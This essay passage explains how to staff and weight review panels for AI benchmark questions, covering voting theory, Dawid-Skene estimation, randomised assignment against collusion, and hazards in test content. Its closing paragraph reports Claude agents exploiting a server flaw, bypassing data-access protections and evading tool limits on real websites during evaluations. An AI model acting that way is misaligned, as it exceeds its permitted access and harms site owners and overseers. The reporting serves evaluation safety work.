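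Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for misleading cases. On their assumptions, large groups can be wrong but are still better than small ones. One assumption is that reviewers are 60% accurate on at least as many questions as they are 40% accurate on, 70% accurate on at least as many as 30%, and so on. The example breaks this condition because its reviewers are 40% accurate on a fifth of the questions and 60% accurate on none, so the panel's accuracy can fall as it grows.

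Uneven difficulty and shared errors are closely related. Across all questions, the errors in the last column are correlated, because one reviewer's mistake is a sign that the question is misleading and that others will get it wrong too. Among the misleading questions alone, the errors are independent, but reviewers are right no more than half the time. Condorcet's theorem requires both independence and competence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that realistic decisions almost never meet both conditions for the same set of cases.

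Organisers should find out which questions are misleading and treat them differently. Two more votes from the same pool will not fix the oganesson question if most of the pool would accept it after a glance at the periodic table. Adding a geochemist might, as might requiring reviewers to find an independent source for the answer key.

### Weighting votes by skill

Condorcet's theorem also assumes equal skill. If an expert with 90% accuracy sits with two colleagues at 60%, the majority is right 79.2% of the time. That is the sum of the chances that all three are right (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32.4%), that the expert and one colleague are right (2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2%), and that only the two colleagues are right (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6%). The panel costs three times as much as the expert alone and is wrong about twice as often. With two colleagues at 80% instead, it would be right 92.8% of the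 time and worth the money.

An organiser who knows how good each reviewer is can give better ones more weight. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, worked out the best weights for independent reviewers. A reviewer with accuracy *p* gets the weight

*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is called the log-odds. The panel adds up the weights of those who accept, subtracts the weights of those who reject, and accepts the question if the result is positive.

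The formula comes from treating each vote as evidence. A reviewer with 90% accuracy is nine times as likely to accept a sound question as a flawed one, so an acceptance multiplies by nine the odds that the question is sound. When votes are independent, their factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
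| 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 40% | −0.41 |

In the example, the two weaker colleagues have a combined weight of 0.81 against the expert's 2.20, so the expert always decides and the panel is right 90% of the time. Six reviewers with 60% accuracy would all have to agree to outvote one with 90% accuracy. A reviewer who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their acceptance counts against a question.

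Nitzan and Paroush also add two terms to the sum. One is the log-odds that a question is sound before anyone has voted, and the other reflects the value of a correct decision on a sound question relative to a flawed one. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time, a tenth of the questions are flawed and both errors are equally harmful, the panel should accept a question that two of the three reject. The votes sum to −1.39, but the prior odds of nine to one add 2.20. Simple majority rule is best for these reviewers only if a false accept is between 2.25 and 36 times as harmful as a false reject. Above 36, a veto rule is best.

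The prior odds can outweigh the whole panel. If only 1% of questions were flawed, a question rejected by all three reviewers would still be more likely sound than flawed. If both errors were also equally harmful, the review would be a waste of money. In practice, keeping a flawed question usually does more harm than losing a sound one, so this is a reason to state explicitly how harmful each error is, rather than to skip reviews.

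Nitzan and Paroush assume that a reviewer is equally good at catching flaws and at passing sound questions. If the two rates differ, acceptances and rejections need different weights. The reviewers who catch 70% of flaws and pass 90% of sound questions are seven times as likely to reject a flawed question as a sound one (70% against 10%), but only three times as likely to accept a sound question as a flawed one (90% against 30%). Their rejections are therefore stronger evidence than their acceptances, but ordinary vote counting gives both the same weight.

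### Estimating skill without an answer key

Weighting reviewers' votes by accuracy requires measuring each reviewer's accuracy, which seems to require the correct verdicts that the panel is supposed to find. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene found a way around this problem for medical records, where several observers may record different things about the same patient. They estimated each observer's error rates even when nobody knew the patient's true condition.

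To see how this is possible, return to the expert with 90% accuracy and the two colleagues with 60%. The expert agrees with each colleague 58% of the time, and the colleagues agree with each other 52% of the time. An organiser can observe these figures without knowing any correct verdict. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, show how to work backwards from them. Let *t* = 2*p* − 1, so that *t* is 0 for a coin-tosser and 1 for someone who is always right. If errors are independent, and each reviewer is equally accurate on sound and flawed questions, the rate of agreement between two reviewers, doubled and reduced by 1, equals the product of their *t* values. The three products here are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. For the expert,

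*t*² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64

so *t* is 0.8 and *p* is 90%. The same calculation gives 60% for each colleague.

However, −0.8 squared is also 0.64, so reviewers with accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would agree with each other exactly as often. The organiser can't use the votes alone to tell a competent pool from one that is wrong in the same pattern, and so has to assume that reviewers are right more often than wrong on average. Bonald and Combes prove that this assumption is enough, provided that at least three reviewers do better or worse than chance.

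Dawid and Skene's method reaches its estimates by repetition. For a panel that accepts or rejects, it estimates the share of questions that are flawed (*f*) and two rates for each reviewer, the share of flaws they catch (*c*) and the share of sound questions they pass (*s*). It goes as follows:

1. Start with a guess at each question's chance of being flawed, for example the share of its panel that rejected it.
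2. Treat those chances as fractions of questions. A question with a 31% chance of a flaw counts as 0.31 of a flawed question and 0.69 of a sound one. A reviewer's *c* is the total of flawed fractions among the questions they rejected, divided by the total among all the questions they judged. Their *s* comes from the sound fractions in the same way, and *f* is the average chance of a flaw over all questions.
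3. Use these rates to recalculate each question's chance of being flawed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 begins with the odds *f*/(1 − *f*). For each reviewer who rejected the question, it multiplies them by *c*/(1 − *s*), and for each who accepted it, by (1 − *c*)/*s*. Suppose that the current estimates are 10% flawed questions, an expert with *c* and *s* of 90%, and two colleagues with *c* and *s* of 60%. The expert accepts a question and both colleagues reject it. The odds of a flaw are

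(0.1/0.9) × (0.1/0.9) × (0.6/0.4)² = 0.028

or a chance of about 2.7%. A simple majority would have thrown the question out. If the expert rejects a question that both colleagues accept, the chance of a flaw is 31%, which is high enough to justify a second look.

Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation, or EM. Each round's estimated rates make the recorded votes at least as probable as the previous round's did, and Dawid and Skene described the procedure as "slow but sure". It can still produce a poor answer if the first guess is poor. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) reports better results when the first guess comes from a separate analysis of the votes than when it is random.

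With few votes, the estimates can also be far too extreme. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) note in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that EM often produces rates of exactly 0 or 1. If a reviewer's estimated rate of catching flaws is 100%, that reviewer's acceptance alone is enough to declare a question sound, however the others vote. Pullin and colleagues avoid this by starting with a weak assumption that reviewers beat a coin toss, equivalent to about eight imaginary past ratings at 60% accuracy. If a reviewer caught all of five known flaws, the estimate would be (5 + 4.8)/(5 + 8) = 75% rather than 100%.

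Small random panels make the estimation harder. If an organiser draws panels of three from a pool of 30, any two members will sit together on only about 7 of 1,000 questions. The organiser can learn almost nothing from so few questions about how often those two agree, so the method has to combine the shared questions of many pairs. In the model that Bonald and Combes analyse, halving the chance that each reviewer judges a given question quadruples the number of questions needed for the same precision.

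### How much does weighting gain?

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares the methods on twelve simulated annotators (people who label data). Five were experts, five were mediocre and two were adversaries who tended to give wrong answers.

| Votes per item | Simple majority | Votes weighted by reliability | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% |
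| 5 | 87.3% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| 7 | 91.0% | 93.2% | 97.0% |

Five votes with Dawid–Skene beat seven with a simple majority, so a committee using it would need two fewer reviews per question. The other weighted rule gained nothing with three votes. However, two adversaries in twelve is a lot for a pool that has passed a qualifying test. When mediocre annotators replaced them, Dawid–Skene's lead over simple majority shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points, which is probably closer to what a vetted committee could expect. The lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators made different kinds of error on the two classes, as would happen with reviewers who are better at passing sound questions than at catching flaws.

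Some AI benchmarks already use Dawid–Skene to settle their labels. *DialToM* (2026), which tests whether models can infer what people in a conversation are thinking and predict what happens next, retained 83.25% of the items for one task but only 54.3% for the prediction task, on which annotators agreed less. Specialists then scored almost perfectly on the remaining prediction items, so their labels are probably clear. Some of the discarded items may have been sound but hard, which is a common risk of removing items that reviewers disagree on.

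The basic model gives each reviewer one set of error rates and does not account for the difficulty of individual questions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which gives each reviewer an ability *a* and each question an ease *b*. The chance of a correct verdict is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*ab*)), where *e* is about 2.718. A reviewer with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a question with an ease of 1, and 60% of the time when the ease is 0.2. At an ease of zero, every reviewer has a 50% chance of being right. A misleading question would need a negative ease, and the most able reviewers would be the most likely to get it wrong.

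Dawid–Skene also assumes that each question has one true answer and that disagreement comes from error. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) argues that this makes it a poor fit when people genuinely disagree, and tests it on conversations that many people had rated as safe or unsafe. The assumption is reasonable when reviewers check whether an answer key is wrong, but when they judge whether a question is offensive, a minority may have a point that the method would record as a mistake.

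### What happens when most reviewers share an error

Dawid and Skene's method estimates each reviewer's reliability from their agreement with the others, so it can overrate reviewers who share a mistake. Suppose that three of five reviewers have the same misconception about chemistry and accept every question that contains it, while the other two reject those questions. The method's first estimate follows the majority and rates the questions as probably sound. It then lowers the reliability estimates of the two dissenters, who appear to reject sound questions, and raises those of the other three. In the next round the dissenters' votes count for less, so the estimated probability that the questions are sound rises further. *Max-MIG* (2019) describes the same problem among junior experts who have all taken advice from one senior, and proposes a method that accounts for it.

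Medical researchers have measured the effect because they use the same kind of model to judge diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated 500 patients, half of them infected, who each took five tests. Four were blood tests that tended to miss the same infected patients. The fifth, a laboratory culture, erred independently of the others and correctly cleared 99% of uninfected patients.

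When the model wrongly treated all the errors as independent, it underestimated how often the culture test correctly cleared healthy people. Its 95% interval should have contained the true figure in about 95% of runs but did so in only 8.3%. This is probably because when all four blood tests missed an infection, the model classified the patient as healthy and counted the culture's correct result as a false positive. Similarly, if four members of a review committee overlook the same flaws and the fifth catches them, the fifth will be recorded as rejecting sound questions despite being the most useful member.

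A model that allowed the four blood tests to err together brought the figure back to 96.9%, and it lost almost no precision when the errors were independent. Keddie and colleagues therefore recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure whether it exists. But they knew in advance which four tests were alike, and an organiser would likewise have to know which reviewers share a background. A misconception held by the whole pool would still go undetected, because no reviewer would disagree with it.

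Treating the best reviewer's verdicts as the truth gave worse results in the simulation. The culture test missed about a third of infections. When the model assumed that this test was perfect, the model's intervals for the blood tests' ability to clear healthy people never contained the true value. If the standard makes errors, a reviewer who correctly disagrees with it is counted as wrong.

A safer check uses questions whose faults the organiser has established independently, because a reviewer's score on them does not depend on what colleagues think. The qualifying test already provides some of these questions, but too few for precise weights. Someone who catches 16 of 20 planted flaws has an estimated catch rate of 80%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If that reviewer is equally accurate on sound questions, catch rates within one standard error of the estimate give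 weights between about 0.9 and 2.1.

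## Why choose the reviewers at random?

Drawing a small panel by lot takes far less work than having the whole pool judge every question. It also stops organisers and reviewers from steering a question to a friendly reviewer, which they could do if organisers picked each panel by hand or reviewers chose their own questions. Random selection also spreads the workload and the reviewers' individual leanings evenly over the test.

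### Dividing the work

Suppose 10,000 questions need review, each review takes ten minutes and the pool has 200 members. Panels of five would produce 50,000 reviews, which would take about 8,300 hours, or 42 hours per member. If all 200 members reviewed every question, the total would be about 333,000 hours, or nearly 1,700 hours per member, which is close to a year of full-time work.

Forty times the work would buy little extra accuracy if reviewers share some of their errors, because more votes can't correct those.

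With small panels, the total work depends on the number of questions, not the size of the pool, so recruiting more people reduces the work each person has to do. If models wrote 100,000 questions, a pool of 2,000 people could review them in the same 42 hours each, provided that 2,000 qualified people exist.

### Keeping people from choosing their judges

Reviewers who have a say in what they review may abuse it, as some have at academic conferences. Many conferences let reviewers bid, or say which papers they would like to review. AAAI (2026), which runs one of the largest AI conferences, told its community that it had evidence of people trying to coordinate their bids privately so that they could review each other's papers. The 2026 handbook of NeurIPS, another large AI conference, mentions a small number of reviewers who bid deceptively in past years. Some reviewers also seek out a paper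 to get it rejected, which Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call "torpedo reviewing" in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*.

If reviewers on a committee could choose their questions, two colluders (reviewers who have secretly agreed how to vote) could volunteer for the same three-person panel and outvote the third member every time. With a random draw, they have to hope that chance puts them together. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people in a pool are colluders. The chance that a panel of *n* contains exactly *k* of them is

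C(20, *k*) × C(80, *n* − *k*) / C(100, *n*)

This is the hypergeometric formula, which applies when nobody can be drawn twice. Of the 161,700 possible panels of three, 15,200 contain two colluders and 1,140 contain three, so colluders hold a majority on 10.1% of panels. The table repeats this calculation for other panels and numbers of colluders.

| Colluders in a pool of 100 | Majority on a panel of three | On a panel of five | On a panel of nine |
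|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 10.1% | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| 40 | 35.1% | 31.4% | 25.8% |

Larger panels protect well against a small conspiracy but poorly against one that includes two fifths of the pool. These figures are for a single draw, but someone who can resubmit a rejected question gets a new draw each time.

The voting rule also matters. Under a veto rule, 20 colluders need all three seats to get a bad question accepted, and they get all three on only 0.7% of panels. But they need only one seat to block a good question, and they get at least one on 49% of panels.

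These figures understate the danger, because colluders can also win without a majority if an honest colleague makes a mistake. Suppose honest reviewers overlook a certain flaw 30% of the time. A panel of three honest reviewers then accepts a question with that flaw 21.6% of the time. With 20 colluders in the pool, a randomly drawn reviewer accepts it 44% of the time (all of the 20 do, and 30% of the other 80). A panel of three accepts it 41% of the time and a panel of five 39%. The two extra reviewers hardly help because 44% is so close to one half. With 30 colluders, a randomly drawn reviewer would accept it 51% of the time, and larger panels would do worse than small ones. A random draw therefore works best with a pool of careful reviewers.

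### Spreading the load and the leanings

If the organiser draws each panel of five separately from the pool of 200, some members will by chance do more reviews than others. The average is 250 reviews each, and about 95% of members would have between 219 and 281. To make the loads equal, the organiser can instead shuffle the pool and divide it into 40 panels, so that after 250 shuffles everyone has done 250 reviews. The questions should be in random order too, because someone who kept track of the panels could work out who was left for the last one in each shuffle.

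Some reviewers are stricter than others, and some dislike particular kinds of question. If the same three people reviewed every chemistry question, an unusually strict panel would leave the test with too few chemistry questions, and a lenient one would let in many flawed ones. Random selection gives each subject much the same mix of strict and lenient reviewers, though it can't remove a bias that the whole pool shares.

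Random panels also let us compare reviewers, because their batches differ in difficulty only by chance. The reviewers in the earlier example, who catch 70% of flaws and pass 90% of sound questions, reject 16% of questions when a tenth are flawed. Over 250 questions, the standard deviation of that share is about 2.3 percentage points. A colleague who rejects 25% is therefore almost certainly stricter, or has noticed something that the others miss. If reviewers chose their own questions, the higher rate might only reflect a preference for difficult subjects.

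### Spare reviewers

Some of the people drawn will be ill, busy or unwilling. If each has an 80% chance of responding, an organiser who draws exactly five gets five verdicts only 33% of the time. Drawing six raises this to 66%, seven to 85% and eight to 94%.

Inviting spare reviewers adds work. Eight invitations produce 6.4 verdicts on average, so 10,000 questions would take about 10,700 hours rather than 8,300. The organiser could instead replace reviewers only when they fail to answer. This takes 6.25 invitations per question on average and wastes no reviews, but each replacement adds another wait.

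An organiser with more than five verdicts has to decide which ones count. Using the first five to arrive would give hasty reviewers more influence than careful ones. A fairer rule is to number the eight people when drawing them and count the verdicts of the five lowest-numbered people who respond by the deadline.

Reviewers who don't respond can also weaken the protection against collusion, because colluders have a reason to respond every time. If all 20 colluders in a pool of 100 respond but only 64 of the 80 honest members do, the colluders make up 24% of those who vote. Their chance of a majority on a panel of five rises from 5.3% to about 8.5%. Paying reviewers for prompt answers would reduce this effect if it raises the honest members' response rate.

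### A third opinion only when the first two differ

Two matching votes decide a panel of three under majority rule, so the third vote can't change the result. An organiser can therefore ask two reviewers first and draw a third only if they disagree, a practice called adaptive redundancy. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the first two disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of questions. Each question then needs an average of 2.32 reviews instead of 3, which saves about 1,100 hours on 10,000 questions.

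For panels of five, the organiser first asks three reviewers, then adds more until three votes agree. This takes 3.63 reviews on average, again without changing any verdict. The savings shrink when reviewers are less accurate, because they disagree more often.

Disputed questions take longer, since the extra reviewer starts only after the first two have finished. The organiser shouldn't tell the extra reviewer about the dispute, because someone who knows about it might look harder for a fault than the first two did. Stopping early also leaves fewer votes for estimating each reviewer's skill.

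AAAI's 2023 conference used an asymmetric version for research papers. According to AAAI, each paper first went to two reviewers. It got at least two more if one of the reviews was positive, if a review was missing, or if a senior reviewer chose to keep it in. A paper could therefore be rejected after two negative reviews, but it needed more than two positive ones to be accepted. A committee that worries more about false accepts than false rejects could do the same, discarding a question after two rejections but asking for further opinions before accepting one. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes using a language model's ranking of papers to decide which ones get extra reviews.

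### Does a random reviewer know enough?

A draw from the whole pool will often give a question to people who don't understand its subject. Suppose that 20 of the 100 reviewers are chemists. By the same formula as for colluders, chemists hold a majority on only 10.1% of panels of three, and 51% of panels have no chemist. A panel without a chemist could easily accept the oganesson question.

The organiser can instead draw reviewers at random within each field. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small conference where one subject has three papers and three reviewers, another has two of each, and every reviewer suits all the papers in their own subject equally well. Giving each paper a random reviewer from its subject then loses no expertise. But a real chemist who knows polymers may not know much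 about noble gases, so drawing from a broad field loses some expertise, while drawing from a narrow one leaves few people to choose from.

Small fields are also easier to capture. Ten colluders in a pool of 100 reviewers would hold a majority on 2.6% of panels of three. If all ten were chemists and only the 20 chemists could judge chemistry questions, they would control half of the chemistry panels.

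Drawing reviewers within fields can also make their workloads uneven. Suppose that chemists make up a fifth of a 200-person pool but 40% of the 10,000 questions concern chemistry. With panels of five, each chemist would spend 83 hours on reviews and everyone else 31. In 2024, NeurIPS had a shortage of reviewers for papers on bandits, a branch of machine learning about choosing between options with unknown payoffs. Reviewers in that area had notably more papers each than those in most others, and the organisers concluded that they needed to recruit more reviewers for it.

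### Quotas

If a court drew twelve jurors at random from a population that is half women, about one jury in seven would have at least nine members of the same sex. Citizens' assemblies, groups of ordinary people who deliberate on a public issue, often avoid such imbalances by setting quotas for sex, age, region and education. A quota reserves some seats for a group and fills them by lot from that group.

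Assemblies use quotas to resemble the population, but a panel of three is too small for that, so its quotas guarantee skills instead. For the question about mitochondria, the organiser could draw one cell biologist, one specialist in writing questions and one person from the rest of the pool. Questions on hazardous topics may also need reserved seats. The cell biologist could still be outvoted two to one, so a quota helps most when a specialist's objection leads to adjudication instead of counting as one vote in three.

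Large conferences already do something similar with reviewers' experience. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of giving every paper a senior reviewer, using 2,446 papers. When the assignment program only favoured senior reviewers, 81.5% of papers got one. When it first filled one seat per paper from the senior reviewers and then the other seats from the junior ones, every paper got one, and the match between reviewers and papers was only 0.2% worse.

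### Limiting the chance of any pairing

Selecting reviewers by field or quota treats everyone in a group as interchangeable. Conferences can usually distinguish reviewers more finely, by scoring how well each one suits each paper based on their past publications, stated subjects and bids. The standard method picks the assignment with the highest total score. This makes the result predictable, and a reviewer who knows how the scores work can bid to get a particular paper.

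Jecmen and colleagues proposed a compromise. The organiser sets a cap, say 50%, on the chance that any reviewer gets any particular paper. A program then chooses a probability for each pairing of reviewer and paper to make the expected total score as high as possible, within the limits set by the cap, the number of reviews each paper needs and the number of papers each reviewer can take. A random draw then assigns the papers according to these probabilities.

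Random selection lowers the average reviewer score less when the second-best candidate is nearly as good as the best. Suppose a question needs one reviewer and the top three candidates score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. If each candidate's chance of selection is capped at 50%, the first two are each chosen half of the time, and the average score is 0.85, or 94% of the best score. If the second candidate also scored 0.3, the average would fall to 0.6, or 67% of the best score.

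The final draw can't treat each pairing separately, because one question might then get five reviewers and another none. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a 50% chance of getting each of two questions. A single coin toss can assign both questions: heads gives Ana the first and Ben the second, and tails swaps them. Each pairing still has a 50% chance, and each question always gets one reviewer. For larger assignments, the program finds a loop of linked pairings like this one and alternately raises and lowers their probabilities around the loop until at least one reaches 0 or 100%. It chooses at random which probabilities go up and which go down, with odds that preserve each pairing's original chance, and repeats this until every pairing is settled.

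The same idea can keep close colleagues off the same panel. If two colleagues each have a 50% chance of judging a question and the program draws them independently, both get it a quarter of the time. If the program links the draws so that exactly one of them gets the question, they never sit together. Jecmen and colleagues showed that a program can do this efficiently when the organiser sorts reviewers into separate groups, such as employers, and bars two members of a group from the same paper. If the organiser may bar any combination of people, the problem is NP-hard, and no known method is fast in every case.

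A 50% cap protects much less than a plain draw, which gives each reviewer in a pool of 100 only a 3% chance of sitting on a given panel of three. If 20 specialists could judge a question equally well, a cap of 15% would not reduce the panel's expertise. Many audit questions probably have a larger number of suitable reviewers than a specialised research paper does, so a committee could often set a much lower cap than conferences do.

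### What the cap has cost in practice

Jecmen and colleagues tested the 50% cap on data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, an AI conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. With the cap, the total score was 90.8% of the highest possible. They also sorted the reviewers at random into groups of 15 and barred members of the same group from reviewing the same paper, which did not lower the score further.

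The researchers also simulated a dishonest reviewer who bid for one paper and against all the others. Under the standard method, the reviewer with the eighth-best match to a paper never got it without bidding but always got it by bidding this way. Even the hundredth-best match succeeded more than a quarter of the time. The cap held the success rate to 50%. The cap's effect on cheating at real conferences is unknown because nobody knows which reviewers cheat. It also does not prevent collusion that begins after reviewers receive their papers.

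A lower match score matters only if the reviews get worse. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) studied this at a 2021 workshop on data privacy, with a cap of 50%, and at AAAI's 2022 conference, where 3,145 senior reviewers judged 8,450 papers with a cap of 52%. The random assignment still produced many of the pairings that the standard method would have made, so the researchers could estimate the standard method's results by giving those reviews extra weight. If a pairing had a 50% chance and the standard method would always have made it, its review counted double. By this estimate, randomisation reduced the reviewers' expertise very little at AAAI and made no clear difference at the workshop. However, the reviewers rated their own expertise, and nobody checked whether they overlooked more errors.

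OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use to manage reviews, has offered the method since 2021, and AAAI used it in 2022 and 2023. In 2024, NeurIPS introduced a variant in which each equal increase in a pairing's probability adds less value than the one before. A pairing with probability *x* counts as its match score times *x* − 0.1*x*². Giving one reviewer a seat for certain is therefore worth 0.9 times the score, while giving two equally suitable reviewers a 50% chance each is worth 0.95 times the score, so the formula favors splitting the seat.

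Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024), who ran the NeurIPS assignment, reported that it kept 98% of the highest possible score and distributed the papers more evenly. But they introduced randomness cautiously. The most likely pairing of a reviewer with a paper still had a 90% chance, and each paper's most likely reviewer had an 86% chance on average, so a well-placed colluder would usually have succeeded.

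Cui and colleagues report that NeurIPS used the same formula in 2025. Their own method adds penalties for suspicious combinations. In a simulated conference with 20,000 papers, their method cut the number of cases in which past co-authors judged the same paper from 163 to 21. Cases in which two people bid for and received each other's papers fell from 86 to 1. The total match score was 2.6% below the maximum. AAAI adopted a method of this kind for its 2026 conference, with capped probabilities and extra terms to encourage diversity and discourage collusion.

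### A draw that outsiders can check

All of these protections fail if the organiser only pretends to draw at random, and nobody who sees only the final panel could tell. For example, with 20 colluders in a pool of 100, an organiser who secretly draws ten panels of three and keeps the one with the most colluders has a 66% chance of getting a colluding majority.

Public randomness prevents this. The organiser commits to the procedure in advance and lets an outside event determine the result:

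1. Publish the list of reviewers, as code numbers if their names are secret, along with the list of questions and the exact rule for the draw.
2. Name a future random number that the organiser can't influence, such as the result of a certain national lottery draw.
3. When the number is known, combine it with the code of the question and the code of each reviewer, and put each combination through a hash function. This is a calculation that turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text.
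4. Give the seats to the reviewers with the lowest results.

Anyone can repeat the calculation and check the panel. But everyone also learns at once which codes are on it. A reviewer can tell an accomplice their own code, so colluders would know when they are on the same panel.

A verifiable random function keeps the result private for longer. Each reviewer has a secret key and a matching public key. The reviewer's computer calculates a result and a proof from the secret key and a public random number. Other people can't predict the result, but they can check it using the proof and the public key, without learning the secret key. Reviewers have to register their keys before the random number is known. Otherwise, they could try keys until one got them a seat.

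*PolyLink* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies this technique to a platform where people lend their computers to run language models. A committee of validators scores the models' answers. For each new committee, every validator calculates a number and divides it by the total number of validators. Those whose remainder is smaller than the intended committee size get a seat. With 100 validators and an intended size of five, each has a 5% chance.

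Because the validators draw separately, the size of the committee varies. In this example, it would have fewer than five members 44% of the time. An organiser who needed at least five would have to aim for about ten, which gives enough members 98% of the time, before allowing for people who don't respond.

PolyLink's security argument assumes that fewer than a third of all validators are dishonest, and its designers acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. Even if it does, a small committee can have a dishonest majority by chance. If 33 of 100 validators were dishonest, about 20% of randomly drawn committees of five would have a dishonest majority. Liu and colleagues tested the platform's speed, scoring and payments, but not the draw.

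## What makes a test question unsafe, and should a majority decide?

Even an honestly drawn panel can miss a danger that only a few specialists would recognise, or one that doesn't appear in the question's text. An audit question can spread knowledge that helps someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, contain private or unlawful material, or distress the people who have to read it. If the system under test is an agent, running the question can also lead it to act on real websites and affect real people.

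### Hazardous knowledge

A question's wording, its answer key and models' responses can all contain hazardous information. The committee can easily overlook the responses because they don't exist yet when it meets. *Biorisk-gym* (2026), a hackathon project that automated the search for dangerous biological abilities in models, generated attack protocols so sensitive that its makers proposed tiered access.

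The simplest policy is to exclude a dangerous subject entirely. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that Humanity's Last Exam banned content related to weapons of mass destruction, as well as open-ended and subjective questions. A high score on the exam is therefore poor evidence about whether a model could help someone make such a weapon.

Testing whether a model has dangerous knowledge requires questions close to that knowledge. An early public attempt was WMDP (2024), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. Its makers asked about knowledge closely related to the hazardous kind and removed sensitive questions before publication. They reasoned that a model without the related knowledge probably lacks the hazardous knowledge too. But a model may have the related knowledge and still be unable to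 do anything harmful with it.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks models to work out what went wrong in laboratory work with viruses. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, virology experts wrote and reviewed its questions, and the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. The remaining questions can still be harmful. SecureBio's *Virology Capabilities Test* calls expert troubleshooting "inherently dual-use", meaning that the same skill serves beneficial research and serious misuse. A full set of questions with correct answers could help someone who intends harm even if no single question is dangerous, and a panel that sees one question at a time can't judge the set.

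SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, describes several of its tests as non-public, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and another on molecular biology. In 2026 it ran four question-and-answer tests on an unreleased model and published a summary of the results. It says its questions range from general biology to practical troubleshooting of agents that someone could turn into weapons. When an outside group does the testing, a developer can get a score without holding a copy of the questions, although the questions may remain in the developer's logs if the model runs on its computers.

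A committee that draws reviewers from its whole pool exposes sensitive questions to many more people than a closed group would. Suppose 400 sensitive questions go to random panels of five from a pool of 200. Each member sees ten on average, and almost certainly every member sees at least one. If the organiser sends the questions to a closed group of ten specialists instead, 190 fewer people see any of them. Each specialist sees many more questions, though, so the organiser has to vet that group more carefully.

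### Private and unlawful material

Language models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) got GPT-2, an early model, to output a real person's name, e-mail address and phone number. A model that writes audit questions could do the same when it names someone in a medical case or a customer complaint. A reviewer can't tell from the wording whether the person is real, so someone has to search for the name and contact details, or a program has to replace them before the panel sees the question.

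Reviewing some unlawful material is itself harmful. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory looked for child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a large collection of image links for training AI models. The project could not view the suspected images, so it compared their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images and had a child-protection organisation confirm matches. LAION-5B was training data rather than a test, but an organiser who takes images from the web for audit questions faces the same difficulty. Sending a suspect image to five people for a vote would repeat the harm, and possibly the offence, so the fingerprint check has to come before the panel, and the organiser should report any match to the authorities.

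### Harm to the people who read the questions

Tests of how models respond to abuse, self-harm or extremism need questions about those subjects, and reviewers have to read them. The best-known evidence of harm comes from content moderators, who decide what social media sites should remove. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. Moderators often see images and video, but text can also cause harm. TIME reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI described lasting distress, and that one had recurring visions after reading a passage.

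A settlement and a news report don't show how common such harm is. In a study closer to auditing, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful responses. Most of the workers surveyed said they had enjoyed it. They had received warnings and could choose their topics, and people who disliked the work had presumably left, so the result may not carry over to reviewers who are assigned questions at random.

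The usual protections for reviewers are clear warnings, the right to refuse a topic without losing pay, limits on daily exposure and access to counselling. The Facebook settlement also required changes to the reviewing software, such as muting videos by default. Text is harder to make less distressing, but a label can tell reviewers what kind of material comes next.

Redundancy weakens these protections, because a panel of five exposes five people to each question. For disturbing questions, the organiser could show the question to one reviewer at a time and stop at the first report of a critical fault. If each reviewer recognises an unacceptable question 90% of the time, an average of about 1.1 people would read it instead of five. If people can refuse topics, the reviewers who remain are those least bothered by the material, and they may accept questions that the rest of the pool would reject.

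### When a question makes an agent act on the real world

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action that its Claude models took on real websites: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

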